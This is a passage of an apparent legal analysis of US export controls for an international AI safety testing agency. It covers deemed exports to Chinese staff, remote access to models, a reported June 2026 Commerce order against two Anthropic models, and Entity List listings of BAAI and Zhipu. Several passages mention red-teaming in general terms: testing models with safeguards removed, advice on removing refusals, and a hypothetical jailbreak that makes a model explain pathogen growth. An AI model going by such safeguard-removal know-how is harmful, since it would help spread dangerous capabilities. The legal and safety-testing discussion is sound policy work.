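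Two Chinese engineers with the same job can also have different rights depending on when they were hired. For some other items under the same provision, such as technology for quantum computers, BIS exempts staff whom a company already employed on 6 September 2024, provided that they are not on a restricted list. Chinese staff who work on gate-all-around chips do not get this exemption and depend on a separate general licence. BIS seems to have had doubts about parts of the policy, since in the 2024 rule it invited comments on a different way of licensing deemed exports of quantum technology.

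### When the meeting is abroad

Once the material is in Geneva, the deemed-reexport rule applies. The agency has to check separately whether it can share the material with its French and Chinese staff. It doesn't need to do this for a Swiss employee who reads the material in Switzerland, because that employee is not from a third country. BIS exempts many of these releases under section 734.20 of the EAR. For example, the agency can share technology with a French employee if the lab could have sent it to France without a licence.

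The conditions are stricter for the Chinese employee. The agency itself must be authorized to receive the technology, either because it has a licence or because it doesn't need one. The employee must be a regular member of staff, meaning someone whose job lasts at least a year or a long-term contractor who works full time for the agency under its direction. The agency must have procedures to prevent diversion, and the release must take place in a country where the agency is located or operates. The agency also needs one of several listed safeguards, such as a security clearance for the employee from the host government, or screening her and having her sign a confidentiality agreement.

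If it chooses screening, the agency has to look for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or salary there, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone, but BIS presumes that an employee with substantive contacts poses a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise.

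This test suits a company better than an international agency. A Chinese employee of a Swiss machine-tool firm might have few remaining links with China, whereas one at an AI agency set up for joint work with China would work with colleagues from Beijing, perhaps every day, and would probably visit family in China too. The agency would do well to ask BIS about its screening plan in advance rather than hope that an official interprets "contact" leniently.

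### Where to put the team

Suppose the agency wants its Chinese employee to read one of the 20 pathogen protocols, which are 1E001 technology. The lab could show it to her in three places.

| Place | Getting the protocol there | Showing it to the Chinese employee |
|---|---|---|
| An agency office in the United States | Nothing leaves the country | Deemed export to China, so the lab needs a licence |
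| The agency's office in Geneva | Export to Switzerland, which needs a licence | No further licence if the agency meets the conditions for regular staff and its own licence does not forbid it |
| The lab's office in California | Nothing leaves the country | Deemed export to China, so the lab needs a licence |

Once the agency has a licence for Geneva, its Chinese employee may be able to read a file there that the lab could not show her in San Francisco without a separate licence, because the exemption for regular employees applies only to releases outside the United States. This is hard to defend on security grounds, since the American lab has less control over the file in Geneva than in its own building.

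The two American offices have the same legal position but different practical risks. A visitor to the lab's office may see unrelated technology on a whiteboard or hear about it at lunch, whereas an agency office would contain only what the lab had sent there. But the lab can log every file in its own office and switch off an account in minutes. For EAR99 material, which is most of what the team needs, these differences matter more for protecting trade secrets than for complying with export law.

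Sharing through a lab's office abroad is a poor compromise. If an American lab's Zurich subsidiary showed the protocol to the agency's Chinese employee, it could not use the exemption for regular staff, because she does not work for the subsidiary. The file would also have to reach Zurich lawfully first.

### The three Chinese citizens

The permanent resident, on secondment from an American lab, is the easiest case. The EAR do not treat him as a foreign person, so showing him controlled technology is not a deemed export, whatever his nationality. But if he carries a pathogen protocol to Geneva, he is exporting it to Switzerland, which needs a licence. If he stays abroad for more than a year without a re-entry permit, he also risks losing his permanent residency and could then become a foreign person in the middle of the project.

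The agency's Chinese employee can read the EAR99 questions and the scoring key in any of the three places. She can also study most chip technology in the United States, but not the know-how for gate-all-around transistors. The lab needs a deemed-export licence to let her read the pathogen protocols in the United States, though in Geneva she may come within the exemption for regular staff. Licence Exception ACE, a standing permission for cybersecurity items, can cover releasing technology for building attack code to her in the United States, but not if she counts as a government end user.

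Judged by nationality alone, the BAAI researcher is in the same position in the United States as the agency's employee. In Geneva he is worse off, because he is a visitor employed by BAAI and the agency cannot treat him as its regular staff. The bigger obstacle is that BAAI is on the Entity List.

The lab's plan to withhold the 20 protocols looks sensible whether or not the team has Chinese members, because the lab would need a licence to show them to a Swiss or French member too. For the other 480 questions, Chinese nationality doesn't create a licence requirement. BIS can issue an order changing what a lab may share, as it did in June 2026 when it barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

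### How many people the rule could affect

American AI research depends heavily on people from China. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* estimated their share for MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank. It used researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, as a sample of top researchers, and the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

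Most of these researchers seem to stay in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 Chinese researchers who had been working at American institutions when they published at the 2019 conference, and found 87 still at American universities or companies. Figures for individual labs are less complete. The New York Times reported that seven of the first 11 recruits to Meta's Superintelligence Lab, announced in 2025, were born in China.

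The deemed-export rule depends on citizenship and residency, which none of these counts measures. A first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing is weak evidence that its holder lacks a green card or an American passport. The 87 who stayed had been in the country for at least six years, long enough for many to get either. The number of Chinese researchers who are legally foreign persons is therefore probably well below the number with Chinese degrees, and is likely highest among recent graduates.

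GAO reported in 2002 that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed-export licence applications in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. Of the approved licences, 72% let nationals of "countries of concern" work with advanced computing, electronics, telecommunications or information security. The department had also screened thousands of visa applications for releases of technology that companies might not have reported, and found 160 cases to follow up.

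Three refusals in a year may understate the rule's effect, because companies have little reason to apply for someone they expect BIS to reject. They can hire someone else or move the worker to a different project, and neither choice appears in the figures. The figures also long predate the 2022 chip controls, so they are a weak guide to how BIS would treat a Chinese AI researcher now.

### The dispute over nationality

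In March 2004 the Commerce Department's Inspector General criticised the rule as too easy to satisfy. The rule considers only a person's most recent citizenship, so someone who was born in Iran and became Canadian counts only as Canadian. The Inspector General recommended that BIS use the country of birth instead. Some entries on the control list cover technology for the "use" of an item, which BIS defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, so instructions for operating a machine do not meet the definition on their own. The Inspector General proposed changing "and" to "or", so that any one of these activities would be enough.

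BIS asked for comments on both proposals in 2005 and received more than 300. Universities were alarmed because, with "or" in the definition, they might have needed a licence to teach a foreign student how to run a controlled instrument. They would then have had to compare their equipment with the control list and ask students where they were born. They also cited a 1985 presidential directive under which the government should classify research that needs protection and otherwise leave fundamental research unrestricted. BIS dropped both proposals in 2006 and appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee.

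The committee, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, reported in December 2007. It found that the rule no longer served its purpose well, and recommended that BIS control fewer technologies but protect them better. On nationality, it recommended that BIS weigh a person's birthplace, earlier countries of residence, current citizenship and activities together, which did not fully satisfy either camp. BIS asked for comments on this approach in 2008, but kept the test of most recent citizenship or residency.

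The security argument has become stronger since then. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a researcher with family in China may find it hard to refuse a request. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems. But Ding's case gives the nationality test only limited support. Google had given him access to do his job, and a deemed-export licence, if he had needed one, would have allowed the same access. His offence was copying the files while secretly working with Chinese companies, which a passport check could not have revealed.

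BIS has tried a test based on employer instead of nationality. The Diffusion Rule's short-lived entry for model weights exempted deemed exports to regular employees of companies based in the United States or a favoured partner country, whatever the employee's nationality. Under that entry, a Chinese engineer at an American lab could have worked with controlled weights, while a visitor from BAAI would have needed a licence. BIS's new control on data centres also depends on where a customer company has its headquarters or ultimate parent, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. An employer test would still miss someone like Ding, but it would stop treating sharing with any Chinese member of a safety team as an export to China.

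The committee's fuller assessment of each person would be fairer than a passport check, but much harder for an international agency to carry out. The agency would have to learn about its evaluators' finances, travel and families, and China might well refuse to let an international body collect this information about its citizens for the US government. Hiring evaluators as long-term staff, instead of borrowing them from national institutes, would be more practical. The EAR already treat regular employees abroad more favourably, and an evaluator paid by the agency has one fewer tie to their home government.

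## Step 3: Letting foreign testers use a model

The Geneva team's main job is to question the American lab's unreleased model over the internet, while the model stays on a server in the United States. For years BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use software in this way was not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that treated such use of two Anthropic models as an export, then withdrew the order before any court had ruled on it.

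### The cloud-computing opinions

The older answer comes from three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore doesn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer takes the results home, BIS does not regard the provider as the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit.

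BIS attached some limits that matter for testing. The EAR cover any unpublished manuals or advice on using the service that the provider sends the customer, and any unpublished program the customer has to install. So a lab that sends foreign testers a private guide to its testing interface could be exporting the guide, even if it isn't exporting the model. An American provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or missiles in certain countries.

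According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), BIS advised in January 2011 that a cloud provider does not become a "deemed exporter" by employing foreign IT staff. The firm read the 2009 opinion as leaving most of the responsibility for controlled files with the customer who stores them. An AI lab can't use that reasoning for its own foreign engineers, because the model on its servers belongs to the lab.

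The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation most like using a chatbot. A company had asked about online shops whose customers run a program on the shop's server instead of downloading it. BIS concluded that nobody exports the software, because the foreign user only sends data to an American server and gets the processed data back. BIS applied this even to foreign government users of certain encryption programs, which are harder to export to governments than to companies. This helps a national testing institute, since it is also a government user. DeButts (2014) concluded that software companies now had a complete picture of how to serve customers abroad without export permission.

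BIS added, however, that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. This hardly matters for a payroll program, which returns the customer's own figures in a different form. But a chatbot's reply can contain information that is new to the user, such as how to grow a listed pathogen. The opinions therefore provide good guidance on the model but much weaker guidance on its replies.

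None of the three opinions concerned an AI model, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. Companies relied on the opinions anyway. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group.

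On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Officials were reacting to a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor.

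Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not. The order concerned foreigners, but the company had no quick way to separate them from American users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that he had decided there were enough safeguards to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The exemption included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense, because the government could check a short list of Mythos 5 users, whereas Fable 5 had been open to anyone.

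Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. S&P Global (2026) later called the reversal partial, but Spencer Fane describes a formal withdrawal, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) also reports that the government rescinded the order.

BIS had sent is-informed letters fairly regularly before, but for narrower purposes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the usual kind, which restricts an American chip or equipment company's sales to particular Chinese customers. BIS has often followed such letters with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic named a product instead of a customer, and it applied to foreigners from every country.

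### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on one provision in the 2018 Act and one in the EAR. Both concern exports, reexports and transfers inside a foreign country. If a person in Geneva can query a model in California without receiving an export, neither provision supports a ban on that person's access.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the replies and any use of the model. The weights are the easiest to fit into the EAR, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees with access to them, and Rozenshtein points out that they could include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

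The government has a stronger case for controlling the model's replies. If a reply from Mythos 5 showed a customer in Paris how to develop attack software by an unpublished method, that reply could be technology under entry 4E001, and Anthropic would have sent it to France. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers such replies. But most replies contain no such information, so he argues that a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

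Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's order did not take this route. He named the two models but did not identify any dangerous replies or any controlled items that the replies would help someone develop. The replies also did not exist yet, and in 2016 BIS had rejected the idea that potential access to technology counts as a release.

The third possibility, that any use of the model is an export, is the broadest and the hardest to defend, because a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access starts to resemble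 a slow transfer of the model.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to approximate source code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison works well for a foreign employee in California but less well for a customer in Paris, because sending object code abroad is an export. How people use the model also matters. Twelve evaluators who ask a few thousand questions about pathogens could not rebuild the model from the answers, and a lab could limit the number of queries to make sure.

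The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might be outside the EAR as published software, since Anthropic had made it so widely available. This argument is risky for Anthropic because the public received the model's replies, not the model itself. Calling the model "published" comes close to conceding the government's argument that giving people access to a model releases it.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown says the bill suggests lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is fair evidence of how they understood the law, but courts are often reluctant to infer much from a bill that has not become law.

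### The emerging-technology power

The first of Lutnick's two grounds was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies". Under section 4817, federal agencies first identify technologies that are essential to national security, taking into account what other countries are developing and how controls would affect American research. This process must include a notice and comment period. The Commerce Secretary then controls the technologies they identify, if appropriate through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

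Those words help Lutnick's case because they describe an is-informed letter almost exactly. But the interim controls apply only to technology that the agencies have already identified, so the letter had nothing to control unless they had identified these models or a class of AI that includes them. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the department had never used this power before.

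On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had gone through the interagency and public process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, S&P Global reported. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. This may be right about letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether a letter under section 4817 must wait until the agencies have identified the technology.

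The section also requires the Secretary to consider restricted countries, end uses and end users when choosing how strict a control should be. A licence requirement that applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese military officer would be hard to reconcile with that instruction.

Another objection came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that sued over the order. It argued that Fable 5 and its replies were "informational materials", which an amendment to the sanctions laws protects from some controls. According to the Harvard essay, the EAR have no such limit. But section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use the power Lutnick relied on here to control technology described in the part of the sanctions law that contains the amendment. Legion's argument against the use of this power was therefore stronger than the essay suggests, although no court has decided whether a chatbot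 or its replies are informational materials.

### The military-intelligence power

Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The section lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and embargoed countries such as Iran. The users are armed-forces intelligence bodies, such as the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU.

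The definition of a military-intelligence use covers only developing, producing, operating or maintaining weapons and other military items in support of one of these bodies, so ordinary espionage with a chatbot might not qualify. But BIS may also act on the basis of the user, if an item is likely to reach the GRU for any purpose.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The firm objects to the order's reach, because BIS had never used this ground to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The best defence of that reach is that Anthropic could not tell who its users were. Blocking only Russian addresses would have achieved little, because a GRU officer could open an account through a company in Germany. This defence applies much better to a public chatbot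 than to a test by twelve people whose names and employers the lab knows.

Kessler told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, for technical assessments. He did not explain why the risk covered every country, or how another lab could tell whether its model would be next. He expected the government to write more rules on releasing advanced models, but told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

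### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). The company makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 Act.

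Legion was a sympathetic plaintiff on the export question because its developers were citizens of a close ally and wanted to use the model as a tool, not to copy it. A decision might have settled whether such use is an export. But the government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its claims, as Sawicki reported on 7 July, so the court never ruled on either ground.

Lawyers can cite the June order as an example of what BIS thinks it may do, but neither the order nor the three cloud opinions bind a court. A lab that gives foreigners access today has long-standing BIS advice on its side and one recent action by the same department against it.

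### What happened to foreign safety testers

Before the order, a foreign government helped test Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced models, tried to break the safeguards before the launch, as did the US government and several private organisations. Together they spent thousands of hours on the testing.

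The institute is a foreign person because it is part of a foreign government. From 12 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Anthropic said in its statement that it was removing access for all users, and it made no exception for testers. The institute must therefore have lost any access it still had to the models, just when outside experts might have checked the disputed weakness.

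Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so organisations anywhere that already had Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could keep it. NewsTimes quotes a sentence that refers loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", but the Harvard essay quotes a more exact passage that names only Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The relief of 26 June probably did not help the institute, because Anthropic described the approved users as a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter covered those organisations' foreign employees, so a British engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 while the British government's testers could not. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, which removed the legal obstacle.

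In September Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.1, without giving the institute access beforehand. The June order cannot have been the legal reason, because it was no longer in force. The EAR also do not require a lab to admit foreign testers, so Anthropic was free to leave the institute out for its own reasons. A suspicion that the US government pressed it to do so is unconfirmed. Kessler's remark about the tools at BIS's disposal gives any lab a reason to be cautious, but it is not evidence that an official asked Anthropic to exclude anyone.

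### The Geneva team's access

The answer for the Geneva agency depends on what the lab provides and whether BIS has sent the lab a letter. The table does not cover the BAAI researcher, for whom some answers differ because BAAI is on the Entity List.

| What the lab provides | Licence needed? | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies through a server in the United States | Not for using the model | BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014; no rule or ruling deals with AI models |
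| A reply with an unpublished protocol for a listed pathogen | Probably | The control on the protocol is law, but nobody has tested whether it covers a model's reply |
| An unpublished guide to the testing interface | No, if it is EAR99 | Law: the guide is subject to the EAR, but no entry names it |
| A copy of the weights, sent to Geneva | Probably not, while weights are EAR99 | Sending them is an export by law; their classification is moderately sure |
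| Any access after a letter like the one of 12 June | Yes | A withdrawn order that no court reviewed |

The lab can therefore give the agency's Chinese employee the same account as her Swiss colleagues. BIS's advice does not require a nationality check for the service, and her citizenship matters only for the information she might get from the model's output. The same applies if the team sends examples to retrain the model, as long as the changed weights stay on the lab's server. Such retraining resembles ordinary cloud computing, although BIS has never given an opinion on it. If the lab's engineers also explain how to remove the model's refusals, their unpublished advice counts as technology, most likely classified as EAR99.

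The model's replies need more care, because the team wants to test the model with its safeguards off, and nobody knows beforehand which reply will contain something unpublished. As with the 20 withheld questions, American staff could read the answers to the most dangerous prompts first and pass on only the public material. This would slow the team down, and the agency would again have to trust the lab. For routine prompts, a filter that blocks detailed protocols would be enough.

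A letter like Lutnick's would stop nearly all of this testing. It would apply to the Swiss and French testers as well as the Chinese ones. The US permanent resident is not a foreign person, but the June letter also required a licence for exports to any destination. If access counts as an export, he and any American citizen on the team would need to leave Geneva and work from the United States.

The lab can at least avoid switching the model off for everyone. Anthropic had a public product and no quick way to sort its users, but a lab with twelve named testers can give each a separate account and close those accounts while its American staff keep working. Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to map every connection to an advanced model, because an automated tool may keep sending requests after people have lost their accounts. The agency would therefore need to check its scoring programs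 as well as its staff, and to save each day's test results in case access ends before the evaluation is finished.

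## Step 4: Working with a Chinese institute on the Entity List

The Geneva team's researcher from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has the same citizenship as the agency's Chinese employee, but BAAI is on the Entity List. An American lab can normally send EAR99 material to China without a licence. It would need one to send the same material to BAAI, and BIS would probably refuse. The lab therefore has to work out what BAAI's listing covers, and whether showing a file to this researcher counts as giving it to BAAI.

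### How an organisation gets onto the list

BIS's *Entity List* page says the bureau first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing now include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the government to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has taken part in such activity or poses a significant risk of doing so. The government doesn't have to show that the organisation broke a law. An organisation can also be listed because of its government's conduct, for example if officials keep preventing American inspectors from visiting it.

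The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members come from the State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee adds an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so an objection from the Defense Department alone would keep an institute on the list. The 2018 Act lets BIS publish an addition without asking for comments first.

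A listed organisation can ask the committee in writing to remove it or modify its entry. BIS then sends a decision, which is final within the agency. Removal is possible if the organisation has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, or no longer poses a significant risk.

An interest in joint research can count in favour of removal. The BIS notice that added the Chinese AI company Zhipu to the list in January 2025 also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. The committee wanted to make energy research with India easier, though it kept on the list Indian reactors that are closed to international inspectors. But the notice relied heavily on the US partnership with India, an argument a Chinese institute could not make.

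### What the licence requirement covers

Each entry gives the organisation's name, aliases and addresses, the items that need a licence, and BIS's policy for reviewing applications. For BAAI and Zhipu, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including an unpublished scoring script that the lab could email to most Chinese universities without a licence.

The licence requirement applies when a listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediate or final consignee, or the end user in a transaction. Routing a file through Geneva therefore doesn't remove the requirement if BAAI will use it. BIS can also tell an exporter by letter that it needs a licence for an unlisted recipient, if there is an unacceptable risk that the recipient is acting as an agent, front or shell company for a listed organisation.

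A lab can use a licence exception only if the institute's Entity List entry allows it, and the entries for BAAI and Zhipu allow none. Licence Exception ACE might let the lab show some hacking technology to the agency's Chinese employee in the United States, but the lab can't use it for BAAI.

BIS reviews applications for both organisations with a presumption of denial, which an applicant can, at least in principle, try to overcome. It applies a harsher "policy of denial" to some other organisations, such as the six subsidiaries of the Chinese computing company Inspur that it listed on the same day as BAAI.

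BAAI's entry also carries "footnote 4", which extends the requirement to some products made abroad with American technology. This matters mainly for hardware, such as a server built in Taiwan. An American lab's own unpublished software and methods are subject to the EAR with or without the footnote.

A listing can interrupt a project almost immediately. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the BIS rule that listed BAAI, took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Goods already on their way to a port could still go through until 24 April, but this grace period did not apply to an American engineer who was halfway through sending BAAI private test files.

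### What a listing leaves free

The licence requirement covers only what goes to a listed institute. An American lab therefore needs no licence to download BAAI's open models, receive its unpublished test methods, or hear BAAI describe in detail an accident with one of its models.

If BAAI emails a private testing program to an engineer in San Francisco, the program becomes subject to the EAR once it is in the United States. If she corrects it and sends it back, she has exported it to a listed institute, even though it came from BAAI. She could publish the corrected version instead, if BAAI agrees.

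Published material is outside the EAR, so the lab can give it to a listed institute and discuss it freely. The two sides can go through a public paper line by line, criticise its statistics and argue about what governments should do. But if someone asks why a published method fails on larger models and an American researcher answers by explaining an unpublished fix, she has probably released technology to BAAI, and that requires a licence.

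The exclusions for co-authors and standards work described in Step 1 also apply to BAAI. BIS wrote the first version of the standards exclusion in 2020 so that American engineers could keep working in standards groups alongside Huawei. The standards exclusion is probably the most useful one for unpublished joint work with a listed institute that isn't yet ready for publication.

The Entity List does not forbid attending a meeting with BAAI, but organisers who confuse the list with the Treasury's SDN list sometimes act as if it does.

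### Zhipu, January 2025

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM family of language models. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with 15 other companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu was the first Chinese company to do so publicly. The signatories promised to set limits on the severe risks they would accept from their models and to work toward sharing information.

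Eight months later, on 16 January 2025, BIS added ten Zhipu companies to the Entity List. It gave its reason in one sentence, saying that they advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". BIS did not name a military customer, contract or product.

Cash (2025), in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*, reported for Reuters that Zhipu strongly opposed the decision and said it had no factual basis. In its full statement, which Geopolitechs reproduced, Zhipu added that the listing would not materially affect its business because it had its own core technology, and promised to keep to "the highest safety standards". Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu had received a footnote 4 designation, but BIS's notice shows none for any of the ten companies.

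The listing is hard to judge on this record. BIS may have had good evidence that it could not publish, and a company can sign safety commitments while also selling to an army. But outsiders can't check the claim and Zhipu can't rebut it, because nobody has described the contract. The safety commitments were probably irrelevant to the committee, because the criteria concern an organisation's threat to American interests and don't include careful testing.

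MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to cooperation. In safety work, the listing would probably hinder private reports of faults in Zhipu's models. Suppose an American lab tests one of Zhipu's open models and finds a simple way to make it explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Although a bare warning that the model is unsafe is probably not technology, a private report on how to reproduce and repair the fault probably is, so the lab would need a licence to send the report to Zhipu, but not to publish it.

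### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, March 2025

BAAI is a government-backed research institute that brings together much of Beijing's AI research. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Western and Chinese scientists there agreed on "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao were among the signatories. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, named BAAI as a promising partner for international cooperation.

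BIS listed BAAI a year after the Beijing meeting, along with the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. It said the two had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and had "developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". BAAI objected that it was a private non-profit institute, called the decision baseless and asked the US government to withdraw it.

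BIS was more specific about BAAI than about Zhipu, alleging both military research and attempts to buy American items. But it gave one explanation for BAAI and another organisation, without specifying whether BAAI worked on the models, the chips or both, or which items it tried to buy.

The safety dialogues don't disprove the allegation. The part of an institute that invites foreign scientists to discuss red lines may have little to do with the part that builds models for the military. This is a reason for the committee to keep the listing, but also to ask whether it needs to cover the whole institute. A narrower entry could exempt EAR99 safety material while still covering chips and model weights. The committee can make this change only if every department agrees.

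### Which Chinese safety bodies are listed

China has no single national laboratory for an agency to invite. The closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to Tsinghua University, eight Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. BIS added one of them, BAAI, to the Entity List about six weeks later. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CnAISDA's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI.

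The table lists the eight members named in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. It also includes a Chinese standards committee that IAPS recommends as a partner, and two companies that China might send to an agency's industry meetings.

| Organisation | What it might do at the agency | Entity List status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Organise scientific dialogues | Listed since March 2025 |
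| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Evaluate models | No listing confirmed |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Advise on industry and policy | No listing confirmed |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Technical research | No listing confirmed |
| Peking University | Technical research | No listing confirmed |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Evaluate models and do technical research | No listing confirmed |
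| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Technical research | No listing confirmed |
| Tsinghua University | Coordinate the Chinese side | No listing confirmed |
| TC260, a national standards committee | Draft standards | No listing confirmed |
| Zhipu | Represent developers | Listed since January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Represent developers | Reportedly approved for listing in 2025, but not published |
| **Count: 11** | | **2 listed, 1 approved but unpublished, 8 with no listing confirmed** |

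A lab cannot treat "no listing confirmed" as clearance, so before it sends anything, it has to search the official list for the organisation's English and Chinese names, aliases and addresses. BIS has listed some institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences individually, including its Institute of Computing Technology, so the lab needs to look for the Institute of Automation under its own name.

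Sharing files with CnAISDA carries a less obvious risk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that its Chinese name means "network", and that its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. A lab might search the Entity List for Tsinghua, find no entry and email a private test method to the network's contact there. If the contact then forwards the file to all eight members, BAAI gets it too. A lab that knows this will happen needs a licence, so it should address the file to one institution and get a written promise not to circulate it.

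Individual researchers can be just as hard to classify. Huang Tiejun, who has led BAAI, is also a professor at Peking University. Before sending an unpublished method to someone in his position, a lab would have to find out which job he wanted it for, and a university email address would not be enough to tell.

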